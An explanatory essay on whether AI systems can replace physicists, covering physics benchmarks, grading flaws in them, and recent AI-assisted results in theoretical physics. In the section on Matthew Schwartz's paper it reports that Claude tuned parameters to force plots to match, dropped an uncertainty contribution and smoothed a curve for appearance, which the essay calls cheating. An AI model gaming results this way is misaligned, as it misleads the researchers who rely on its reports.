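# Can AI systems replace human scientists, and are returns to physics diminishing?

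## What would it mean for AI to replace scientists, or for returns to physics to fall?

Automating science means giving machines work that scientists would otherwise do themselves. Computers took over long calculations from people generations ago. In the 2020s, automation has spread to many more tasks, with AI systems reading papers, writing programs, deriving formulas and drafting manuscripts. Some people expect them to take over the rest of a scientist's work. A separate, older debate, mostly among economists, is about whether the same amount of research produces less progress than it once did.

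Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI systems fifty unpublished calculations from current theoretical physics, and the best system got 49 right. But they also reported in October that such systems, working on their own, had affected theoretical physics less than mathematics and had made no notable breakthrough in physics. This was still true on 4 December, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese survey of AI in theoretical physics.

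The lack of a notable breakthrough by AI systems does not show that they fall short of an ordinary working physicist, because hardly any human physicist makes one in a given year and the systems have had only months to try. A near-perfect score on calculations also leaves the other parts of research unmeasured.

### The systems and the physicists

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text until it can predict how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems. An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it run code, search the web and take many steps without a person directing each one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. Kagan-Kans (2026) explains in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling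 with the AI revolution* that a fair benchmark needs questions whose answers have never appeared online, because a model may have memorised any that have.

Agents are only part of AI in science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes three categories: predictive models trained on scientific data, a kind of model researchers have used for decades; assistants that help with reading, design or analysis; and autonomous systems meant to make discoveries with little guidance. Success in one category is weak evidence about another, since a program can forecast the weather very well without being able to choose a research topic.

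Theoretical physicists build mathematical descriptions of nature and work out what follows from them. Experimental physicists design, build and run apparatus to measure what nature does, and they analyse the data. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes Richard Feynman's well-known account of the method, in which physicists guess a law, compute its consequences and compare them with experiment. Fundamental physics is the search for the basic laws of matter, forces, space and time. Much of physics instead studies materials, fluids, plasmas and living things, and a claim about one kind of physics may be false of the other.

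### What a research project consists of

Suppose a physicist wants to find out whether axions exist. (Axions are hypothetical low-mass particles, one candidate for the unseen dark matter in galaxies.) Someone first has to decide that axions are worth looking for over other things, then read what earlier searches did and what they ruled out. The next step is to form a hypothesis, such as that axions passing through a certain solid will occasionally turn into light, and calculate how often that should happen. Then the team designs an experiment and runs it, analyses the data, checks that the signal is not stray light or a faulty sensor, and explains the result to people who will look for flaws in it.

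The calculation in the middle of that list, the rate at which axions in a solid turn into light, is one of the fifty problems the agents faced. It is well-defined, meaning that the question is fixed and the answer can be checked against a known standard. The list as a whole is open-ended research, in which the researcher must also choose the question, judge weak evidence and decide when to change course. Chandra and colleagues make the same point about their own test, explaining that a theorist has to build a theory, ask the right broad questions about it and turn those into something computable before reaching a calculation with a checkable answer. Research taste is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

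Others divide scientific work differently. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, lists eight steps, from surveying the existing evidence to communicating the findings, and stresses that researchers return to earlier steps when a failed experiment exposes a design flaw or a surprising result calls for a new hypothesis. Agrawal and colleagues use four stages (question, idea, design, test) and multiply the productivity of each to get the productivity of the whole. No list is the correct one, but any of them shows why speeding up one step need not speed up the whole project by as much. If calculation takes two months of a ten-month project, making it instant still leaves eight months of other steps, which are then the bottleneck.

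### Three claims about replacement

"AI can replace scientists" may mean three quite different things, and the evidence for each looks different.

The narrowest claim is that AI replaces scientists at a single task. In the model of research in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a laboratory hands a task to a machine only if the machine can do it and does more of it per dollar than a person. Calculation in theoretical physics now seems to meet both conditions. The agent's answers cost under three dollars each, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. But machines have taken over whole tasks before without replacing scientists. Jones notes that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix, which would take a lifetime by hand, and that progress in understanding the economy has not sped up by anything like that factor.

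A wider claim is that AI does a whole research project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a partial example, The AI Scientist, which produced a manuscript that passed peer review at a machine learning workshop. The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all such submissions, whatever the verdict, and the paper acknowledges that the work does not yet match the best human science. The choice of field matters as much as the standard of the manuscript. An experiment in machine learning is a computer program, so the system could run the entire loop in software, whereas a project in solid-state physics needs a physical sample.

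The broadest claim is that a field needs no human scientists at all. Besides completing individual projects, AI would have to decide which projects a field should take on, notice when a whole research programme is no longer productive, and settle disputes over evidence well enough for others to build on the outcome. Some writers think people will still be needed because someone must answer for the results. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, expect researchers to shift from creators to curators, who outsource the intellectual work but keep the responsibility. DeBardeleben likewise argues that authority has to come from an institution that others can hold to account. This seems right, but it only supports keeping people in charge, and someone can run a laboratory without doing science. If the curators no longer understand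 the work, the field has lost its scientists in most of the ways that matter, even if it still employs the same people.

### Substitutes and complements

When AI does a task, whether people have more or less left to do depends on whether AI is a substitute for their work or a complement to it. A substitute can replace another input, while a complement makes the other input more valuable. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, describes both effects in one laboratory, where AI lets the group take on more work but also does work that researchers used to do.

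The best-documented case comes from biology. Structural biologists determine proteins' three-dimensional shapes by experiment, which can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more for a single protein. AlphaFold2, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the protein's chemical sequence, and in July 2021 the company released 365,000 predicted structures at once. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) counted the structures that researchers solved by experiment from 2017 to early 2024 and found no decline after the release, even though the predictions seemed to be a direct substitute for experiments.

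Part of the reason is how the experiment works. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the protein's shape from the pattern of scattered X-rays. The last step is easier and faster if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021 that starting shape had to come from an earlier experiment, and for unfamiliar proteins there often was none. Now researchers can start from an AI prediction instead, so AI complements the experiment by making it easier. By the end of the period, among proteins solved from a starting model, researchers were using an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of those with no close relative in the archive, compared with about a tenth of those with one.

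Hill and Stein found that the total number of experiments stayed about the same, whereas one would expect an increase if AlphaFold were purely a complement to experimental work. Perhaps AlphaFold is replacing some experiments while encouraging others, or perhaps something else determines how many are done. Hill and Stein also allow that specialists may prefer to keep doing the work they were trained for, and that better models could still displace the experiments.

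Whether AI replaces experiments also depends on the use. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, says the predictions are very useful for broad comparisons of proteins across evolution, and there a prediction can plausibly stand in for an experiment. For designing a drug to fit a protein, however, the laboratory says "there is no substitute for experimental data". Because the same program can be a substitute for experiments in one use and a complement to them in another, it makes little sense to ask which one AI is in general.

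### What diminishing returns are

The second debate is about returns to research, which can be average or marginal. Let *R*(*L*) be the number of results a field produces in a year with *L* researchers, while its instruments, equipment budget and existing knowledge stay fixed. The average return, *R*(*L*)/*L*, is the number of results per researcher. The marginal return, *R*(*L* + 1) − *R*(*L*), is the number of results one more researcher would add. Returns are diminishing when the marginal return falls as *L* grows, so that each additional researcher adds less than the one before.

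The numbers below are invented. Each further thousand researchers adds three-fifths of what the previous thousand added.

| Researchers | Results per year | Average per researcher | Added per researcher in the latest thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 1,960 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 4,000 | 2,176 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Total progress more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the average return falls by nearly half and the marginal return by almost four-fifths. Someone could read the table correctly and report either a flourishing field, by looking only at total progress, or one in trouble, by looking only at the marginal return. A funder deciding whether to hire should care about the marginal return, but historical statistics mostly give averages, because nobody can directly observe what the last person hired contributed.

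The table also holds the state of knowledge fixed, but knowledge accumulates over time. A thousand physicists in one decade may discover less than a thousand did in the decade before, because their predecessors already made the easier discoveries. Economists call this "fishing out", and Jones models it with a separate term from the one for research inputs. Fishing out can lower the return per researcher even when the number of researchers stays constant. The total rate of discovery then falls too, unless the field grows fast enough to make up for it.

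Either kind of decline can occur in a field that still has much left to discover. In quantum gravity, the attempt to bring gravity and quantum theory under one description, the central questions are all open. But the field is short of measurements, and Huxiu notes that the machines needed to observe the relevant effects are far beyond present technology. Another hundred theorists might therefore add very little.

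The word "results" is also a problem because results are not all worth the same. Researchers have at least five ways of measuring research productivity, and according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) they do not rise and fall together. Whether productivity is rising or falling can depend on the definition. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the economists' usual measure, which compares a technology's percentage growth with the number of researchers, can fall while the absolute output of each scientist rises, and they give semiconductors as an example.

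### Why the two questions belong together

If returns to research labour are falling, cheap labour becomes more attractive but can also achieve less. Suppose a researcher in the invented field costs $200,000 a year and a sponsor will pay up to $500,000 for one more result. The second thousand researchers produce extra results at about $333,000 each and the third thousand at about $556,000, so the sponsor stops at two thousand researchers and 1,600 results a year. If an AI system could do everything a researcher does for a tenth of the price, the sponsor would go up to seven thousand workers, but yearly results would rise only by about half, to about 2,430. If the pattern continued, no number of workers could raise yearly results above 2,500.

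That ceiling comes from the particular numbers. If results had grown with the square root of the workforce, so that four times as many people produced twice as much, the same price cut would have taken the sponsor from about 1,400 results to about 12,500. Both patterns are diminishing returns by the definition above, so to say what AI labour is worth, one has to know how steeply returns fall. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automated research may raise output by far more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it, but says that nobody yet knows whether it will.

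The example also treated AI as a perfect substitute for a researcher, which is disputed. DeBardeleben considers the objection that capable agents should also make it easier to choose questions and check answers, since both involve reasoning, and accepts it in part. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. An agent could calculate the axion rate for every solid on record and still not know whether axions exist. Jones therefore thinks enormous gains are possible in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but that progress in particle physics, where much of the work is experiment, may speed up only modestly even with superintelligent machines.

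## How well do AI systems solve well-defined problems in theoretical physics?

Calculation should be the part of physics where AI agents are most likely to match physicists, because it depends least on new measurements and anyone who has the right answer can mark it. Agents do seem to match physicists on TheoPhysEval, though only a year earlier the best models failed nearly every problem on a similar test. Much of the change is real progress, but some comes from faulty marking on the older tests.

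### The fifty problems

Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for problems that came from current research, had a known answer that nobody could guess, and had no published solution. The last condition excludes many important problems, because physicists who solve them will want to publish. Some contributors went back to their notes for a calculation they had never published. More often they took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it until the old answer gave no clue to the new one. The contributor could then get the answer by modifying existing code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and adapt it. Supervisors often set this kind of exercise for new graduate students.

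The organisers asked for the hardest problems that met these conditions, but did not remove those that AI could solve. If they had removed every problem that current models could solve, scores would have been low however able the models were.

Seven of the problems come from quantum field theory and six from gravitation and cosmology. Others concern glass, flowing air or viruses that infect bacteria. In one problem, two players hide in different holes out of three and take turns bombing a hole, and the solver has to find each player's best strategy. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set.

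Physicists usually want a formula as the answer, but formulas are hard to mark because one expression can take many equivalent forms and solvers choose different symbols. Using a second language model as a judge would add its own mistakes. The organisers instead gave numerical values for the quantities in each problem and asked for numerical answers. In the axion problem, for instance, the contributor had originally wanted a general formula for the rate. The organisers added a coupling strength, a refractive index and an axion speed, and asked for the rate at two particular axion masses. They also gave values for some quantities that don't affect the answer, so that the list of inputs doesn't reveal which ones matter.

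### One problem step by step

One of the problems is to find a Page time. Black holes slowly give off radiation, and according to quantum theory the radiation is entangled with the hole, meaning the two are correlated in a way that has no counterpart in everyday physics. Entanglement entropy measures how strongly they are entangled. It grows at first, but it cannot grow forever if black holes preserve information, and the Page time is when it stops growing.

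Theorists can calculate this with holography, a correspondence that turns some questions about entropy into questions about geometry. The entropy is proportional to the area of the smallest surface that fits certain edges, much as a soap film takes the smallest area its wire frame allows. The problem concerns a black string in a curved four-dimensional spacetime that ends at two sheets called branes. A black string is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension. One possible surface passes through the string's horizon from one side to the other, and its area grows with time. Another runs to a brane and has a constant area. The smaller of the two gives the entropy, so the Page time comes when the growing area equals the constant one.

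To get a numerical answer, a solver first has to decipher a very terse problem statement and find an earlier paper by Geng, Karch and colleagues on a similar question in five dimensions. The solver then has to rewrite the equations for four dimensions, which is straightforward but takes some care.

No formula solves the new equations, so the third step is to solve them numerically. The equations break down at the ends of each surface, so a program cannot start exactly there. The usual remedy is to work out an approximate solution near the ends and then "shoot" across the gap. The program guesses an unknown starting value, follows the equations to the far side, measures how far the result is from the required condition, and corrects the guess until it fits. Once both surfaces are known, the solver compares their areas to find the time at which they match.

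One of the organisers, who had co-written the five-dimensional paper, took about a day to do this. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, the few other experts with the right background would have taken several days.

### Five agents, with and without the web

Each agent worked without hints on a small virtual machine where it could write and run programs, and it usually had up to eight hours per problem. Chandra and colleagues tested every agent on the problem set twice, once with web search (the realistic track) and once without (the isolated track). GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI, Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

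| Model | Harness | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Antigravity | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Codex | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 21 | 26 | $6.23 at list price |

Removing web access made surprisingly little difference. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from specialist papers, which a human would have to look up, so Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the literature. GLM did better without the web, mainly because on the realistic track it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

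The weaker agents made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted at once. On the Page time problem, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the five-dimensional paper unchanged in four dimensions. Opus made subtler errors. In a problem about particles drifting in a whirling fluid, it used the starting conditions from a related paper instead of those in the question. It made this error only when it could search the web.

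With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The agents saw a plotted curve and had to find a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round numbers as coefficients. Whoever drew the curve started from the equation, which is much easier than finding the equation from the curve. The intended solution also depends on some play on the wording. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers sometimes have to bend a rule to explain slightly imprecise data.

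The organisers initially thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the contributors, they found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones every time. This is impressive, but the marking would probably miss a mistake that Astra and an expert both made, because people check an answer when the two disagree.

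Each agent ran once on each track, and a language model can answer the same question differently on another run. If one treats the problems as a random sample, 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. The gap between Astra and Opus on the realistic track is weak evidence that Astra is better. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved and three more, but if two equally good agents differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time.

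Other limits are harder to quantify. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that solutions leaked to the models. The problems are not a representative sample of physics, because the team recruited people they knew and because checkable calculations are easier to find in some fields, such as quantum field theory, than in others. The comparison with world experts uses estimates of how long experts would take and includes no scores from human solvers. Every problem also applies known techniques to a new case, which the organisers describe as turning the crank.

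### From 6% to 36% on CritPt

Such results would have been surprising in early 2025. That February, Chung, Gao and colleagues released TPBench, a benchmark with problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to research level. The models of the time failed to solve most of the research-level problems.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. More than fifty physicists wrote 71 challenges from their own research, each about as difficult as a warm-up project for a junior graduate student, and broke them down into 190 smaller tasks. To make the answers hard to guess, they included a quantity less tidy than 0, 1/2 or π in nearly every one. Many different physical systems share such simple values, so a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. The best model, GPT-5, averaged 5.7% on the full challenges, or 12.6% when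 it could run code and search the web.

Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led an early independent evaluation with 9.1%, The Decoder reported. In 2026, Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, a harness for physics problems, reached 31.4% with the later Gemini 3.1 Pro, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 30.6%. The harness alone raised the score of one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, from 8% to 21.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, a public ranking by an independent testing firm, with 35.7%.

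That last figure is hard to reconcile with TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems were on average more advanced than CritPt's, yet their best agent scored 98%, while no model has passed 36% on the original CritPt. Part of the explanation may be that Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt without an agent harness, but the older tests also had flaws.

### Errors in the benchmarks

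For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists, mostly at Yale, re-marked six benchmarks by hand. On four of them, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from before Astra, had originally been marked wrong on every attempt at 250 questions. The physicists found that the question or the official answer was defective in 143 of these cases, and that the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in another 95. The model had made a real physics error in only 12.

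Some of the grading errors are elementary. One question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls with a fourth on top, and the official answer is √6/18 times a ball's weight. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 1/(3√6) times the weight, which is the same number, and received no credit. Defects in the questions themselves tend to be subtler. One CritPt challenge asks for the lowest energy of a model of interacting spins without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

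The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores before and after the corrections. The last column multiplies each score by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 95.5 → 91.3 |
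| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 22.6 → 47.3 |

These increases have different causes. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the number of right answers went up several times over, mostly because the old graders could not recognise equivalent formulas. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large set of expert-written questions called Humanity's Last Exam, the model got slightly fewer answers right than before, but its percentage rose because the auditors had removed 86 questions. They had looked for defects only among questions the model had failed, so they would have kept any faulty question where the model happened to match a wrong official answer. The corrected scores on the first four benchmarks are therefore probably a little too high, though Ansari and colleagues note that the model often had a correct solution to the questions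 they discarded.

CritPt's official answers are private, so the auditors worked out their own for the 56 challenges they had the expertise to check. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those before anyone repaired a question. Faulty questions therefore explain little of the gap from 32.3%, and most of it must come from how the two groups ran and marked the test. Ansari and colleagues suspect the official grader, but they also gave the model a harness with tools and do not separate the two effects.

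Later results on CritPt partly support them. Its creators have released a revised version, and Artificial Analysis found that seven leading models solved 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each of those models must therefore score at least 43% on the revision, which is higher than any model's score on the original. But Artificial Analysis lets models run code on the revised version, so the improvement may not be due entirely to better questions and marking.

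Physics questions at this level are difficult to write so that they have exactly one right answer. Experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, but the Yale audit still found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges it covered.

Nobody has re-marked GPT-5's original answers, so we can only roughly estimate progress since 2025. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored 5.4% on CritPt under the old marking, almost the same as GPT-5, and 28.2% after the audit. If the old marking lowered GPT-5's score by about as much, the best models went from solving perhaps a quarter of such problems to nearly nine-tenths in about a year. That is still very fast, but the starting point was higher than people thought.

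Contamination, where a model has already seen a benchmark's questions or solutions in training, can inflate its score. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on public exercises and examinations, so their high corrected scores are less informative than scores on CritPt or TheoPhysEval, whose problems were new.

### Marking the argument as well as the answer

All of these tests give credit for a final answer, but a physicist also needs the argument behind it. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore divided each problem into parts and checked whether the solver had justified each step. In 63 of their problems, models have to derive a published result from stated premises. In the other 43, Zhang and colleagues changed a condition in a published theory, so some of the old formulas may no longer hold. Models have to notice this and derive the replacements.

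The five models tested, none of them from the newest generation, often solved most of a problem but not all of it. In the published results, GPT-5.6 Sol got 88% of the parts right on average but completed only 68% of the problems. Across all five models, more than half of the incomplete solutions missed just one part. GPT-5.6 Sol usually went wrong by stating a result without the derivation the problem required, and a test that marks only final answers would not detect this.

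On the problems with changed conditions, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67 when the models could use algebra software and look things up, but the number of conceptual errors stayed about the same. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 79% of these problems with tools and 74% without. Some of the lost marks may be due to marking errors, as they were on the older benchmarks.

Models can also train on problems of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that training on derivations from the automated process that built PHYRD raised a small Qwen model's score on FrontierScience, a science benchmark from OpenAI, from 61% to 72%. Developers can evidently generate practice material for well-defined problems, so cheaper models may keep getting better at them.

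The real errors that remain look more like carelessness than ignorance. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions on which GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three times out of four. In one, the model found the correct factors (48, 16 and 128) on every attempt, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. In another, about a projectile that explodes in flight, it used a centre-of-mass rule that holds at a single instant, although the fragments could land at different times.

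### The use of a near-perfect score

A test cannot separate the best agents or measure further progress once they answer nearly every question correctly. For this reason, Artificial Analysis has already dropped the 30 problems in the revised CritPt that all seven models solved, and it ranks models on the other 40. Because only hard problems remain, a low score on that subset will be weak evidence of how models do on a typical research calculation.

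TheoPhysEval shows that physicists can now give an agent a clearly stated calculation with a known method and expect the right answer. Chandra and colleagues think some of their problems are therefore no longer suitable as first research projects for students, except purely as practice.

In real research, an AI system's answer is harder to rely on because there is no official solution to compare it with. If a project needs twenty calculations in a row, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about two in three. Repeating each calculation helps only if someone can tell which attempt to believe. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol produced a right answer at least once in four attempts on 91% of questions, but a single attempt was right only 79% of the time.

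Problems in a test like this also need known answers, so an expert has already established that they are solvable and roughly how. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using GPT-based harnesses like those that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents made much less progress than they had in mathematics and did not fully solve any of the problems. Physicists had not solved them either, but near-perfect calculation was evidently not enough. One possible reason, which Chandra and colleagues have noticed in their own work, is that current agents are not good at finding a simpler problem that is still interesting when the original turns out to be too hard, as a good researcher would.

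## What have AI systems contributed to physics research so far?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, AI systems did most of the technical work behind several new results in theoretical physics. People posed all of these problems, and in most cases physicists already expected the answer or knew a method for finding it. The later results needed much less supervision than the first, but they were still calculations and proofs within existing theories.

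### A calculation under supervision

In late December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, spent two weeks getting Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a physics paper. When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. The distribution of this number has a kink, the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations give nonsensical results. Schwartz wanted a prediction that works there. He would give this kind of problem to a second-year graduate student, since it had established methods and a clear endpoint, and he was confident he could solve it himself.

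He first asked all the leading models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. He then coached Claude through the work, allowing himself to give only text instructions and not to edit files or paste in his own calculations. Three models drafted a plan with 102 tasks, and Claude worked through them, summarizing each so that it could look up the results later. By the third day it had a twenty-page draft that looked professional.

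Much of the draft was wrong. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors that made them disagree. When plotting the prediction's uncertainty, Claude left out one of the three standard contributions because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make the plot look better.

The worst error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into pieces that can be calculated separately. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything later in the paper depended on it. Schwartz also missed the error at first, and then needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Claude then derived the right formula after a short instruction. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms, so their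 agreement didn't guarantee that a calculation was correct. The paper went through 110 drafts.

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year student, or three to five months alone. Both figures are one physicist's guesses, but if they are right, Claude made him six to eleven times faster than working alone. The speedup over working with a student is larger, but that comparison is less fair because a student spends much of that time learning the subject.

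The finished paper contains a new factorization theorem and experimentally testable predictions, which a follow-up project is comparing with data. Schwartz thinks it may be his most important paper, because of its method rather than its physics. Anthropic published his account, but so much of it describes Claude's cheating that it doesn't read as promotion.

### A pattern in gluon collisions

The next result, in February 2026, depended more on a good guess than on a long calculation. Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To find the probability of a particular collision, physicists compute its scattering amplitude. Each gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on how it spins relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if exactly one gluon has minus helicity.

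In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found that the usual argument that these amplitudes are zero fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, called half-collinear. The formulas for the amplitude there quickly become long, growing from one term for three gluons to thirty-two for six. But in one region the value is always 1, −1 or 0, which suggests that a simpler formula exists. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a compact formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The team checked the result by hand against a standard method for building up amplitudes one gluon at a time, and against several conditions that any correct answer must meet.

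No collider could observe these amplitudes, because gluons with ordinary momenta cannot line up like this in our spacetime. The formula applies to momenta that are complex numbers, or to an imagined spacetime with two dimensions of time. Theorists often learn about a theory from such cases, but Guevara and colleagues say the role of these amplitudes is not yet understood. In March a second paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. In one case an expression with 44 terms simplified to a product of three short factors.

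Other theorists have noted the result as an exception to the rule that such amplitudes vanish. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeats the argument for the general rule and then cites the half-collinear case.

Two of the five people who signed the gluon paper work at OpenAI. Another signatory, Andrew Strominger, was sceptical at first. According to Harvard's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), early versions of ChatGPT had given him clever-sounding answers that did not stand up to scrutiny. Schwartz thinks physicists still had to point the models in the right direction in this project and others like it.

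### An identity open since 2014

By the middle of 2026, a model could find a proof that specialists had failed to find. When balls are packed together at random, the pile becomes rigid at a certain density. Physicists call this jamming. Near that density, quantities such as the number of very small gaps between balls follow power laws. In 2014 Francesco Zamponi, future Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and three colleagues published a theory of jamming in infinitely many dimensions, where the mathematics is easier. It predicts the power laws from three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The team calculated that *a* is about 0.29213 and *b* about 0.70787. However precisely the team computed them, the sum of *a* and *b* came to 1, but nobody could prove that it was exactly 1.

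In *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, Parisi and Zamponi (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.7 found the proof almost by itself. The conversation took 40 prompts. In most of the early ones, the two physicists asked Claude to solve the equations numerically, and they asked for a proof only at the end.

The proof uses two functions from the theory. One, *p*, comes from a probability and is always positive, while the other, *f*, goes from 1 at one end to 0 at the other. The equation for *p* contains *a*. The crucial step is to multiply that equation by *f*(1 − *f*) and integrate, after which most of the terms cancel and leave

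*c*(*D* − 2*N*) = (1 − *a* − *b*)*K*,

where *D*, *N* and *K* are the integrals of *p* times (*f*′)², *f*²(1 − *f*) and *f*(1 − *f*). The 2014 theory already required *D* to equal 2*N*, because a jammed packing is always on the verge of instability. The left side is therefore zero, and if *K* is not zero, *a* + *b* must be 1. To show that *K* is positive, the proof uses an equation of a type that also describes spreading populations, which keeps *f* between 0 and 1.

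Parisi and Zamponi checked the argument. They found inconsistencies in an early version, which Claude corrected, and they cut some obscure, unnecessary passages. They published the full conversations, so anyone can see how much help Claude had. The proof is rigorous by physicists' standards but not by mathematicians', because it assumes that the theory's equations have a solution of the expected form.

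Specialists already believed the identity was true because of numerical evidence. The proof matters because other researchers had used a quite different argument, based on the mechanics of the packing, to derive the same relations between the power laws. Parisi and Zamponi have now shown that the two approaches describe the same kind of instability in infinitely many dimensions.

### Nine loops for about a thousand dollars

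In August 2026, Matt von Hippel, a science journalist who used to work on scattering amplitudes, challenged AI companies to solve one of his old field's big problems. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*, a post on his blog 4 gravitons, he suggested several, including the six-particle amplitude at nine loops in N=4 super Yang–Mills. Physicists use this theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force, as a testing ground. Each loop is roughly another level of precision and makes the calculation many times harder. Von Hippel chose these problems because they seemed to need more computing power than academics have, so an AI system that solved one would have found a way around a physical limit.

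Anthropic employees took up the challenge. Peter Woit of Columbia University, who has followed the field's use of AI in blog posts such as *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026), says they asked Claude which of the problems it was most likely to solve, gave it a one-sentence instruction, and then mostly told it to keep going. In one message, they said they were going to sleep and wanted an update every four to six hours. On 1 September they sent the answer to Lance Dixon, a leading expert on these amplitudes, who had a way to check it.

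In *It Got to My Field*, von Hippel estimates the cost at about $1,000, with at least 90% going to running the language model and the rest to the calculation itself. Woit estimates $1,000 to $2,000.

Von Hippel was impressed, but less than his challenge might suggest. The method, which physicists had refined over several papers, needed much less computing power than he had expected, so there was no limit for Claude to get around. Another group obtained most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. He concludes that the episode shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do. He doubts this would have been possible six months earlier.

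Anthropic paid von Hippel to write a guest post about the result for its science blog. He says he charged roughly his usual rate as a journalist, signed no confidentiality agreement and agreed only to light edits. Dixon checked the answer, so the payment is no reason to doubt it. But the account of how little help Claude needed comes from Anthropic's employees, and von Hippel had not seen the logs of Claude's work. Other physicists can test that account because Anthropic used a publicly available model.

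### Putting quantum field theory on firm ground

The two main results of October 2026 concerned the mathematical foundations of theories that physicists already use. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a one-year visit to OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on an old problem with the weak nuclear force. For the strong force, physicists can replace continuous space with a grid of points, which makes the theory precise enough for a computer to simulate. This is much harder for the weak force, because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. In 1998 Martin Lüscher worked out a simple case, and Craig had a strategy for extending it. Astra then led the proof, and the 123-page paper went through several rounds of revision by Craig and outside experts.

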